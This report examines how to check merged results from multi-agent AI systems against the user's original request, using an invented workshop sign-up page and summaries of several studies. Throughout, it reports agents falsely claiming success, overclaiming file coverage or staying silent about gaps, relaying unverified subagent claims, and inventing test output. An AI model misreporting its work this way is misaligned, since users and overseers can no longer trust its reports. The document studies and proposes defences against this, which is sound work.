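# Checking merged agent results against the original request

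## How a request is split among agents and put back together

A multi-agent system splits a user's request into parts, gives each part to a separate AI agent, and combines the results. The combined result can fall short of what the user wanted even when every agent has done its own part correctly. Checking it against the original request is meant to catch this before the user does.

The agents in this report are built on language models, which take in text and produce more text. A language model becomes an agent when the software around it lets it use tools, for example to run a command, open a file or query a database. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. In *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a definition from Erik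 Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. They use "agent" only for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", and "workflow" for systems in which models follow a pattern fixed in advance.

One agent can do a whole job alone, but its context window, the text the model can take into account at once, fills up with file listings, test logs and abandoned attempts. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists what tends to go wrong on long jobs in a single window. The model may declare a security review done after 35 of its 50 items. It tends to prefer its own results when judging them. Details of the original objective can also be lost each time the software condenses earlier text to make room. Splitting the job among several agents, each with its own window, is meant to remedy these problems.

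An orchestrator splits the request into subtasks, gives each one to an agent called a worker, and collects the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both call workers "subagents", and much of the literature calls the orchestrator the "main agent" or "lead agent". The merged result is the single output made by combining the workers' outputs.

The orchestrator is often an agent itself. In *SemaClaw* (2026), the orchestrator breaks up the task, picks the workers and settles the order of work while the job is running, without planning the dependencies beforehand. An ordinary program can also do the coordinating. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model can write a script that starts one worker per step, waits for all of them, and then merges their outputs.

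*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three coding agents that differ in how results come back. OpenAI's Codex starts workers individually, and its main agent keeps working while their messages arrive. Kimi Code launches a batch of workers from a shared template and waits until the batch ends. Claude Code uses a script that lays out stages with explicit dependencies between them.

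What passes between orchestrator and worker matters more here than the timing. A handoff is any point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input, so a simple job with three workers has six of them: three briefs going out and three results coming in. Both directions are narrow. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a worker normally starts with a fresh window and sees neither the user's conversation with the orchestrator nor the orchestrator's tool results. It may get the project's standing instructions and a set of tools, but everything particular to the job has to be in the prompt that the orchestrator writes for it. On the way back, only the worker's final message returns. (A "fork", a worker that copies the whole conversation so far, is the exception on the way out. Its result comes back just as narrowly.)

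The orchestrator reads a report of the work and sees the work itself only if it checks. A success report is the worker's own statement, within that report, that its subtask is done.

Anthropic advises giving each worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries, a passage Willison also quotes. The list does not include the user's own words. OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends a similar division, in which the main agent holds the requirements and decisions while the workers return summaries. This is sensible, but it means the complete set of requirements may exist only in the orchestrator's context window, where no worker could notice if one were lost.

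### An invented example: the workshop sign-up page

The following case is made up. A user asks an agent system for a sign-up page for a workshop, with five requirements:

- R1: people enter their name and email address.
- R2: nobody can sign up twice.
- R3: there are at most 40 places.
- R4: everyone who gets a place receives a confirmation.
- R5: the organiser can download the list.

The orchestrator sees a form, a database and an email, and starts three workers.

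| Worker | Brief from the orchestrator | The worker's own tests, all of which pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Build a page where visitors enter a name and an email address. | A complete entry goes through. An empty name or a malformed address brings up an error. |
| Database | Store the sign-ups. Refuse a second entry for the same address. Stop at 40. | A new entry goes in. The same address again gets a refusal, and so does entry number 41. |
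| Email | Send a confirmation when someone signs up. | A simulated sign-up produces exactly one message, to the right address, with the right name. |

Three agents truthfully report success, and the orchestrator connects their parts in one project. Pressing the button on the form triggers a "sign-up" event. The email brief was to send a confirmation "when someone signs up", so the orchestrator attaches the email code to that event. It also passes the visitor's details to the database code. It tests the page with one entry, which is saved to the database. The confirmation arrives, and the orchestrator tells the user that the page is ready.

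Forty people sign up. Then Dana, the 41st, opens the page:

1. Dana enters a name and an address, and the form accepts both.
2. The sign-up event starts the email code, and Dana receives a message confirming a place.
3. The database code counts 40 entries and refuses to add another.

Dana now has a confirmation but no place. Someone who forgets having signed up and tries again has a milder version of this problem. The database rejects the second entry, but a second confirmation has already gone out. On the morning of the workshop, the database holds a list of 40 different people, as R2 and R3 require, but the organiser can't get it because there is no download button.

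Every test in the table would still pass. The email worker tested with a simulated sign-up and no database, and the database worker tested with direct entries and no email, so neither tested the two together. The orchestrator's single trial did combine them, but it used a new address while places were still free, and in that case it doesn't matter whether the email or the database step comes first.

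R4 is also ambiguous. The broken page satisfies its literal wording, because all 40 people who got a place received a confirmation. But the user evidently meant that everyone who got a place, and nobody else, should receive one. A test that checked the database for a message to each person on the list would pass.

### Work that no one owns, and parts that do not fit

The two faults have different causes, and both causes are general.

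R5 failed because no agent was assigned to it. The orchestrator divided the request by the kinds of component it recognised, and "the organiser can download the list" doesn't clearly belong to any of them. It is partly a page and partly a database query, and it has a different user from the rest. The same thing happens in real runs. Li and colleagues describe a run in which Kimi Code was rebuilding a software package. It assigned five workers to parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a mock client, but none to the core module, even though one worker reported that the missing pieces were blocking end-to-end tests.

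The confirmation failed because two parts did not fit together. Each did what its brief asked, but neither brief defined "signs up". The email worker took it to mean that a visitor had pressed the button, while the database worker took it to mean that an entry had been saved. Programmers call an agreement on such points an interface contract. It specifies which part calls which, in what order, and what each passes to the other. Here, one line in at least one brief would have been enough (send the confirmation only after the database has accepted the entry), provided the orchestrator connected the parts to match. Li and colleagues report a simpler case, in which one worker's code returned file permissions as an integer while another worker's tests expected a string such as "755".

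*SemaClaw* distinguishes three places where a failure may start: the orchestrator's decomposition, a worker's execution, and the handoff between them. In this example, R5 was lost in the decomposition, and the confirmation went wrong in the handoffs, where a vague phrase replaced a rule. No worker's execution was at fault, so even a thorough check of each worker against its own brief would find nothing wrong.

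Let B1, B2 and B3 be the three briefs. A worker's tests are evidence that its part satisfies its own brief. For the page to satisfy the request, it must also be true that any three parts satisfying B1, B2 and B3, connected the way the orchestrator connected them, together satisfy R1 to R5. The workers' tests don't check this. It is false here, both because no brief mentions a download and because the email brief allows a message to be sent before the database has responded.

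Success on the parts therefore does not guarantee success on the whole. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) draw a related conclusion from 27 papers on agent failures, finding that competence at sub-skills does not reliably lead to success on the complete task. Much of their evidence concerns single agents making plans and tool calls, so it supports the principle but gives no failure rate for merged work. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends orchestrators and workers for jobs that divide clearly into subtasks with little dependence on one another. The sign-up page seems to be such a job, but deciding when to send the email makes its subtasks depend on one another.

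Delegation does not by itself include a check of the combined result against the original request. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that orchestrators implement "coordination contracts" and not "verification contracts". Their schematic orchestrator treats a job as complete when the output contains a completion marker, no tasks remain open, and the declaration of completion has held over at least two confirmations. The broken sign-up page could meet all three conditions, because R5 never became a task and so could not remain open. Their orchestrator is an illustration, not a survey of products, and the main agents that Li and colleagues studied are supposed to verify the combined work as well. But someone has to add that verification and decide what to check and what to check it against.

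### Where a check can sit, and what can carry it out

A checking stage is any step that inspects a result before the system accepts it. There are three natural places for one.

Checks can be made at each handoff between agents, both on the briefs going out and on the results coming back. In the example, comparing the three briefs with R1 to R5 shows that none of them covers R5, before any worker writes code. The comparison might also lead a checker to ask what "signs up" means, though a checker could easily overlook that. Checking the results against the briefs, which most people think of first, would miss the gap because the email code runs and does what its brief asked.

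After merging, a check can exercise the combined product. A short script can sign up 41 different people, which would produce 41 confirmations but only 40 database entries. This is the natural point to find parts that do not fit, since all the parts exist together for the first time. The check can miss R5 entirely, because a page with no download button otherwise works.

Before the orchestrator declares completion, a check can look for the part of the merged result that meets each requirement in the original request. Nothing in the result meets R5, so the job is not finished. The standard is the user's own wording, or the parent goal behind it, meaning the outcome that all the subtasks together are supposed to achieve. The orchestrator's list of subtasks can't be the standard, since the fault may lie in that list.

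Claude Code can run checks at two of these moments, when a subagent finishes and when the main agent is about to stop. It does this through hooks, which are commands or model calls that the software triggers at set points in a run. If a check fails, the model receives the reason and keeps working. The stop hook fires whenever the main agent finishes a response, whether or not the task is complete, so a check placed there also has to handle ordinary pauses.

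The same hooks illustrate the two kinds of checker. An executable check, such as the 41-person script, runs something and passes or fails based on the outcome. A model judge is a language model that is asked whether a result is acceptable. The simplest hook version makes one call to a small model, which returns yes or no with a reason. In Anthropic's example, the model is asked whether all the requested tasks are complete. Such a judge works only from the text the hook passes to it. If that text is the orchestrator's positive closing message about the sign-up page, the judge may well return yes.

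The two kinds can overlap. Claude Code also has a hook that starts a separate agent to read files and run commands before it answers, with a default limit of 60 seconds and up to 50 turns of tool use. That agent is still a model judge, but it could open the project and search for a download function. Anthropic labels these agent hooks experimental and recommends plain commands for production use.

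## How far to trust a worker's report of success

Many orchestrators are designed to accept a worker's success report without inspecting the work behind it. The coordination contract that Romanchuk and Bondar describe covers only whether each agent followed the protocol and reached a declared end state, not whether the output is correct. They see nothing wrong with an orchestrator that only coordinates, but a problem arises when the next stage treats a finished process as a verified result.

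Romanchuk and Bondar's simplest example is a function that accepts a worker's output if it contains the text "tests: pass". A worker can write that line without running any tests. Every component can then meet its specification, and a human reviewer can approve the change because the automated checks are green, without anyone having run the tests. Romanchuk and Bondar expect reviewers to rely more on such signals as agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Their argument uses schematic code and no measurements, so it explains how a false report would get through but not how often workers send one.

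### Claims compared with the state of the environment

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the state of the files, database or program contradicts the claim. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of one. The agents in this study worked alone, but their closing messages play the same role as a worker's success report.

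Most of the data comes from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools that change the company's records. A program then compares the final state with the state the task required. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard and sorted the 1,730 failures by their closing messages. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

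Text patterns are a crude way to detect false successes. A run might truthfully report a refund but fail because the agent forgot something else, and the patterns would still count it as a false success. Advani labelled 200 of the failures by hand and agreed with the patterns on 91.5% of them.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, records agents' claims of success in a form that doesn't require interpreting prose. Its agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated personal apps such as email, payments and music, then record "success" or "fail" in a database field. Unit tests check separately whether the apps ended up in the right state. Among failed runs with a recorded status, the agent recorded "success" in 1,425 and "fail" in 454, so 75.8% were false successes.

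That figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data. Advani left out the other two because they always wrote "success" when they finished, whatever the outcome. An orchestrator reading that field would learn only that the agent had stopped. The models were also old, from the generation of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so 75.8% is a poor guide to what a current worker would do.

The tau2-bench models are more recent, and they differ widely. False successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, 30–35% for two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before answering, but Advani found that this reasoning tended to explain why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

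The sharpest contrast is between domains. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in the retail tasks, where only the agent can change the records. (The paper's introduction gives 44–52% for these two domains, a wider range than its own results show.) In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state independently, the share was 3%. These results don't establish that a second party with access to the facts reduces false reports of success, because the telecom domain had only 15 of them, is the only domain of its type, and differs from the others in many ways. Advani presents the contrast as an observation that would have to be tested in more such environments before anyone could call it causal.

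All these percentages are shares of *failures*, but an orchestrator holding a success report needs to know the chance that the report is false. Advani's counts allow a rough estimate for the airline and retail tasks, which had 4,538 successful runs and about 600 false successes. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 12% of such claims were false, or 16% if all the ambiguous messages also count as claims. Overall, 22% of runs in those domains failed, so a success report cuts the risk of failure by about half at best.

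The risk also grows with the number of workers. If three workers each have an independent 12% chance of sending a false success report, the chance that at least one report is false is 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%. With ten workers it is about 72%. Workers on one job often run on the same model and may share a misunderstanding, which would concentrate the false reports in fewer jobs. Either way, an orchestrator that merges many unchecked reports should expect some to be wrong.

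### Why model judges missed false successes

One remedy is to have another model read the record of the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judges on tau2-bench: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each returned a verdict and a confidence level, which Advani converted into a score for how suspicious the run looked.

The metric was AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best result of any judge under any prompt was 0.640.

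The prompts included most of the easy fixes. One gave the judge a checklist of completion criteria, another told it to go through the run turn by turn, and a third removed everything the agent had written, leaving the customer's requests and the tool outputs. Advani also gave some judges the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent never saw, and the best of them reached 0.632. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score overall when the prompt left out the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.576. Four of the five judges did at least slightly better without the message.

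This fits Advani's explanation that judges treat confident language as evidence of completion. Judges' suspicion scores for failed runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the closing message was confident than when it admitted failure. A checking stage that relied on such judges would mostly send back work from agents that had already admitted failure.

Advani reports that judges failed on AppWorld too, with a best AUROC of 0.537, but that result is weaker than it looks.

 

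All 200 runs in that test had failed. In half of them the worker falsely claimed success, and in the other half it admitted failure. A judge that correctly marked every run as incomplete, with equal confidence, would score 0.5, so a score near 0.5 doesn't show whether a judge is good or useless.

Much simpler classifiers worked better. Advani trained them on word frequencies in labelled runs, and they reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were absent from the training data. When such a classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. Advani compares this with 13% for the best judge, but the two were tested on different mixes of runs. The published recall and precision imply that about 7% of the classifier's runs were false successes, against about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of runs are false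 successes, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of them can catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

The classifiers also transfer poorly between kinds of work. One trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored no better than about 0.69. Anyone using one needs labelled failures from their own kind of work, and Advani found that 50 to 100 examples of each class recovered most of the lost performance.

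None of the five judges could query the database, so they inferred the outcome from a record of the run. They are also older than the models developers now use for judging. The result is evidence against asking a model whether a transcript sounds finished, but it doesn't show how well a current model would judge if it could inspect the work.

### Claims compared with what the agent did

Advani counts a report as a false success only if the task failed. An agent can also misreport its work when nobody knows whether the task failed, for example by claiming to have read a file it never opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) call this overclaiming. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, they measured it in more recent models by comparing each agent's final response with the log of its tool calls.

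The benchmark has five review jobs: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, and turning a backlog into a sprint plan. Each involves between 100 and 519 files, and all the files for a job fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested. All the tools worked and no input was missing. Agents were prompted to report how they had scoped their review, and they ran in ordinary commercial software such as Claude Code and Codex.

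The criterion for reading was lenient. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in any tool result, from the main agent or a worker. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then received the agent's final response, its saved report and the measured list of unread files, and classified what the agent had said about its coverage. This task was much narrower than the one Advani's judges had, because the prompt already listed the unread files.

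In 67.9% of 1,140 runs across twelve models, agents left at least one file untouched. The agent claimed a full review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues count both as misleading, for a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs that claimed a full review | Incomplete runs silent about the gap |
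| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two jobs only) | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% |
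| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% |

Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but in two thirds of its incomplete runs it did not report what was missing. A checker that looked only for false statements would usually find none.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was partial.

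Agents that read the right lines didn't always report correctly either. In the proof review, some agents approved a faulty proof after restating the faulty step in its correct form and describing every step as justified. A log of opened files can reveal that an agent claimed to have read something it never opened, but it can't show that the agent understood what it read.

These rates come from jobs that Smyth and colleagues designed to be demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore aren't a good guide to short tasks. The researchers also developed the jobs mainly against Claude Opus, which may have tilted the comparison between companies.

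They suspect the cause is training that rewards reports that look complete, since a grader who sees only the final response may prefer a confident one to one that lists its gaps. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI had earlier trained its models to admit failure on impossible tasks, and that the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

### What delegation changes

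Smyth and colleagues also gave six Claude and GPT models the same five jobs under two instructions. One required the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and the other forbade it. Each condition had 600 runs.

With delegation, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of planted defects that agents reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

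Over all runs, misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%, because far fewer reviews had a gap to hide. The rise among incomplete reviews is harder to interpret. The 195 reviews that stayed incomplete despite delegation may have differed from the 342, so the comparison doesn't prove that delegating makes an agent less candid. One plausible mechanism, which the experiment didn't test, is that the main agent receives only the workers' final messages. It may not know that a file went unread, and it then presents the combined review as complete because every worker said that its share was.

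Internal reports and preliminary measurements at Anthropic suggested that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", according to a review printed in the model's *System Card* (2026). For the review, Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 objected that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future assessments. The passage shows that Anthropic's staff had seen the behaviour, but the card doesn't give a rate.

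The same card shows how a false report can originate in a single worker. When Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's training runs, it found that the model sometimes invented execution output or submitted programs without testing them. In one case, the model wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" in its reasoning and handed in the program. Anthropic also measured a substantial improvement in how readily Opus 5 disclosed bad or lazy behaviour, and it reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

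### What a usable report contains

A worker's report is useful to the extent that the orchestrator can check it without redoing the job. For that, the report needs to include the command the worker ran, its output, a list of what the worker did not do, and the location of the evidence. Neither Advani nor Smyth and colleagues tested a report format, so this list is an inference from the failures they recorded.

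In the workshop example, the database worker might have reported "Sign-ups are working and all tests pass", which was true and of little use. A better report would look like this:

| Item | Database worker's report |
| --- | --- |
| Command | `pytest tests/test_signups.py`, run on the final version of the code |
| Output | 3 passed, 0 failed |
| Not done | No test together with the form or the email code. No test of two people taking the last place at the same moment. |
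| Evidence | Full log in `logs/signups.txt`. The limit of 40 is in `signups.py`, in the function `add_entry`. |

The command the worker ran matters most, because the orchestrator or an ordinary program can run it again and compare the results. Output copied into the worker's message is weaker evidence, because models sometimes invent it. A log saved by the surrounding software is better, since the worker didn't write it.

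The "not done" line would have been the useful one here, because the orchestrator would have learned from it that nobody had tried the database and the email code together, which is where the fault was. For a review, the equivalent is a count such as "143 of 240 files opened" with a list of the unopened files, which a program can compare with the log of tool calls. Smyth and colleagues asked for the scope of the review in their prompts, but most incomplete runs misreported it or left it out, so an empty "not done" line also needs to be checked.

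## Writing the checks from the original request

A worker can only report what it left undone from its own brief, so no worker in the sign-up example could have reported the missing download button. Whoever checks the merged page needs a standard that covers the whole job, and the user's original request already contains most of it.

Requirement tracing means linking each requirement in the original request to the part of the result that meets it, and to the evidence that it does. Software engineers keep such links between requirements, code and tests, although *R2Code (2026)*, which uses language models to recover them, notes that they are often missing. An agent system can create them at the start:

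1. Save the user's message word for word where every agent can read it. Restating it is risky. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed short factual claims through five agents in a row, each of which summarised the text for the next. With the same small open model at every stage, 63% of the claims kept their meaning. When each claim travelled in a record with its source and status, 97% did. These were claims and not user requests, and the record may have helped just by giving the model a field to copy.
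2. Split the message into statements that are each either true or false of the finished product. Small words matter here. The prompt in *RubricRefine (2026)*, a method for checking programs that use tools, tells the model to cover every binding detail, including qualifiers, filters and exclusions.
3. Add what the user evidently needs but did not write, and mark each addition as inferred. The user can then strike it out.
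4. Give every requirement an owner, meaning the agent responsible for meeting it, and a form of evidence, such as a test log or a database query.
5. Write the checks before any worker starts, because checks written afterwards tend to describe whatever the workers built. Then test the checks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, a benchmark based on paid freelance jobs, confirmed that their tests accepted two different correct programs for each job and rejected one that broke a single requirement on purpose.
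6. Keep the checks where workers cannot edit them. Workers still need to know the requirements, and any detail that a check relies on, such as how to start the program. Otherwise correct work will fail.

For the sign-up page, the result is a table like this one. The two rows marked "I" are inferred.

| | Requirement | Owner | Check | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | People enter their name and email address | Form worker | Submit one entry through the page | The new database entry |
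| R2 | Nobody can sign up twice | Database worker | Submit the same address twice | One entry, and a refusal on the page |
| R3 | There are at most 40 places | Database worker | Submit 41 different people | A count of 40 entries |
| R4 | Everyone who gets a place receives a confirmation | Email worker and database worker | After the 41 submissions, look for a message to each person in the database | The list of sent messages |
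| R5 | The organiser can download the list | | Download the list and compare it with the database | The downloaded file |
| I1 | Nobody without a place receives a confirmation | | Look for a message to person 41 | The list of sent messages |
| I2 | Only the organiser can download the list | | Try the download as an ordinary visitor | The refusal |

The gap at R5 shows up as soon as the orchestrator fills in the owner column. No worker has started yet, so fixing it takes one more brief. R4 has two owners, so their briefs have to agree on what "signs up" means. I2 is easy to overlook until R5 has its own row, when someone may notice that the list is a file of names and addresses.

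### Why the plan is the wrong source

If the orchestrator had written its checks from its own plan, R5 would be missing from the checks as well as from the work, so the table would have no blanks and every check would pass. Checks that a planner writes for each subtask can show that a worker departed from the plan, but they can't detect a mismatch between the plan and the request.

Agents often miss requirements while planning. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, had agents build 50 Python packages from requirements documents, then classified 1,000 of the requirements that the agents failed to meet. The agents had overlooked 27.9% of these while planning and had misunderstood or oversimplified another 22.2%.

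They also compared ways of dividing the work. A developer agent followed by a tester agent met 49.5% of the requirements on average. Adding a designer agent, which wrote a design document for the developer, cut this to 27.7%. The developer still had the original requirements, but Zeng and colleagues suspect, though they didn't test this, that it treated the design as authoritative and copied its mistakes. The drop was large with both models they used, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, but those models are now old.

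The same study shows that an agent's own tests reveal little. Agents passed 93% of the tests they had written themselves but 60% of the tests adapted from the original packages. Another agent adapted those tests, so some of the failures may be due to its mistakes.

A requirement can also make it into the plan but get lost in the merge. *AgentCollabBench* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a configuration agent that passes on a verified software image while a security agent names a different one. A third agent merges the two into a complete, valid deployment file that lacks the verified image. Across four smaller models, constraints were lost more often where branches converged than in a simple chain, because the merging agent tended to drop constraints that only a minority of its inputs contained. A check for a valid deployment file would pass this one, so the check has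 to look for the verified image itself.

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes a design that keeps these standards separate. The check on a single step uses only that step's specification, the check on assembled parts uses the decomposition, and the acceptance check on the final answer uses the request. A controller enforces each verdict, so an agent can't overrule the check on its own work. Afoud and Wu have built only part of the design and tried it on a handful of questions with one small model, so the paper is more useful as a design to copy than as evidence that the design works.

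### The Specification Gap experiment

R5 is an extreme case because a whole requirement vanished. More often, a brief keeps the requirement but omits some of its detail. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, measured the harm from missing detail when two agents each write part of one program.

The experiment used 51 tasks from ClassEval, a benchmark in which a model writes a Python class, a set of functions that share stored data. Each task came in four versions. The fullest described every function, named the data structures, and gave examples. The second left out the examples. The third simplified the descriptions and did not name the data structures, so "add to the job_listings list" became "Publish positions". The last gave only the functions' names and inputs.

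In one condition, a single agent wrote the whole class. In the other, two agents each wrote half of the functions without seeing the other's code, and a program joined the halves. To provoke disagreement, Chacón Sartori told one agent to store data in lists and the other to use dictionaries, which are incompatible with lists. Unlike the single agent, the two agents also couldn't see the code that sets up the shared data. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

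| What the agents received | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full descriptions with examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Names and inputs only | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Losing detail lowered the scores in both conditions by about the same amount, leaving a gap of roughly 30 to 35 points. The gap was similar with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Better descriptions therefore raised the score of split work a great deal, but it was still not as good as one agent's work.

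Part of the gap comes from the hidden set-up code. In a follow-up on 50 tasks, the gap from splitting the work was 15.7 points when everyone could see that code and 19.8 points when nobody could. The two agents kept their opposing instructions in the follow-up, so its results don't support Chacón Sartori's inference that the gap isn't an artefact of those instructions. It is still unknown how much two agents would lose without such instructions.

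A second experiment, on 53 tasks, tested what could repair the damage. Two agents again each wrote one half from the barest version, and a third agent merged the halves. The merging agent received either the barest version or the full one, with or without a conflict report, a program-generated list of places where the two halves treat the same data incompatibly.

| What the merging agent received with the two halves | Tests passed |
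| --- | --- |
| Names and inputs only | 52.7% |
| Names and inputs, plus the conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full descriptions | 88.9% |
| Full descriptions, plus the conflict report | 82.3% |

A single agent with the full descriptions scored 88.3%, so the full descriptions restored all of the lost performance and the conflict reports added nothing. The reports were usually accurate, since in the first experiment the joined code failed in 97% of the cases where the detector flagged a task at the barest level. But a merging agent that knows one half uses a list and the other a dictionary still doesn't know which the class should use. In one task, a class that keeps student grades, the merged code passed 14 of 31 tests with the bare descriptions alone, 2 with the conflict report added, and 30 with the full descriptions and no report.

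I would be cautious about calling this a repair, though.

 

The experiment supports giving the complete request to whichever agent merges the parts, but it doesn't show that the split work contributed anything. A merging agent with the full descriptions can ignore both halves and write the class again, and its score is what a single agent would get by doing so.

### How well models write the list

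In most agent systems a model will write the requirement list. The closest measurements of how well models do this come from research on rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for judging an answer. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write criteria for 1,147 instructions without seeing any answers, then compared them with criteria from five automatic methods. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the experts'. Some of those extra criteria may be reasonable, but they didn't make up for the missing ones. When GPT-5.1 had to pick the better of two answers, it was right 54.6% of the time with its own criteria and 82.9% with the experts', and generating more criteria didn't close the gap.

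The omissions tend to fall at the edges of a task. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications (2026)* reports that a model extracting requirements from informal descriptions kept the main sequence of operations but often dropped completion guarantees and ways to detect failure. For the sign-up page, that would mean keeping the form but dropping the requirement to refuse the 41st person.

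Invented requirements do as much harm, because a result usually has to pass every check. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, graded reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. Hand-written checks passed 96–98% of the correct reports, while checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2–8%. Most of the false alarms came from checks for things the task had never requested, such as advice on fixing the weakness. Even small errors add up: if ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of sound results, and do so independently, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, get through. (The person who wrote the hand-written checks knew which flaws the reports might contain, which no orchestrator does.)

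When the model reviewed its own list of checks, starting from a hand-written one, it added demands until the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. It also deleted useful checks. Of 186 deleted checks, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to a false alarm. Freezing the checks derived from human verdicts and testing every other change against labelled examples kept 9 of 10 lists within five points of their starting quality.

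Leaving out the list doesn't solve the problem either. When Asgari and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for a verdict without any checks, it passed every report that had missed a finding. For a requirement table, a reasonable compromise is to have each row either quote the user's words or be marked as inferred, and to prevent agents from changing the quoted rows.

### Tracing the merged result back

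The table links the request to the result. A merged document also needs links from each statement back to the worker and the source it came from. *Data Journalist Agent (2026)* describes a system that does this for articles. Its inspector links each fragment of the page to the line of code that produced a figure, or to an outside reference.

A link from a claim to its source doesn't show that the claim is correct. In an example from *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra had to find how many shares of a games company an investment group held. It answered 256, a number that appears in the filing but belongs to one firm in the group. The group held 2,854,645. Errors of this type, where the agent copies or calculates a number correctly but attaches it to the wrong thing, made up 67.5–81.8% of the failing claims from the three agents tested. Zhu and colleagues detect them by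 comparing each number's entity, concept, period, unit and scope with what the agent said about it. They also record the first stage at which the error appears, which for merged work would let the orchestrator identify which subtask to send back.

For code, *ReqToCode (2026)* puts the links in the program itself, so code without a valid requirement link fails to build. This catches code that nobody requested. It doesn't catch R5, a requirement with no code, which shows up only as an empty row in the table.

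### Vague requests and unwritten requirements

All of this assumes that the request states the requirements, but real requests often leave some out. The 100 jobs in *SWE-Clar* each paid a freelancer at least $4,000, and each begins with an incomplete request. A simulated client knows the full requirements and answers questions before the coding starts.

| Model | Jobs passed without asking | After asking | With complete requirements |
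| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

A job passed only if the program passed every test. The tests relied on details such as how to start the program, so an agent that guessed had little chance of passing. A real client may also be slower and less sure than the simulated one. Even so, no checking stage could have derived the missing requirements from the opening message.

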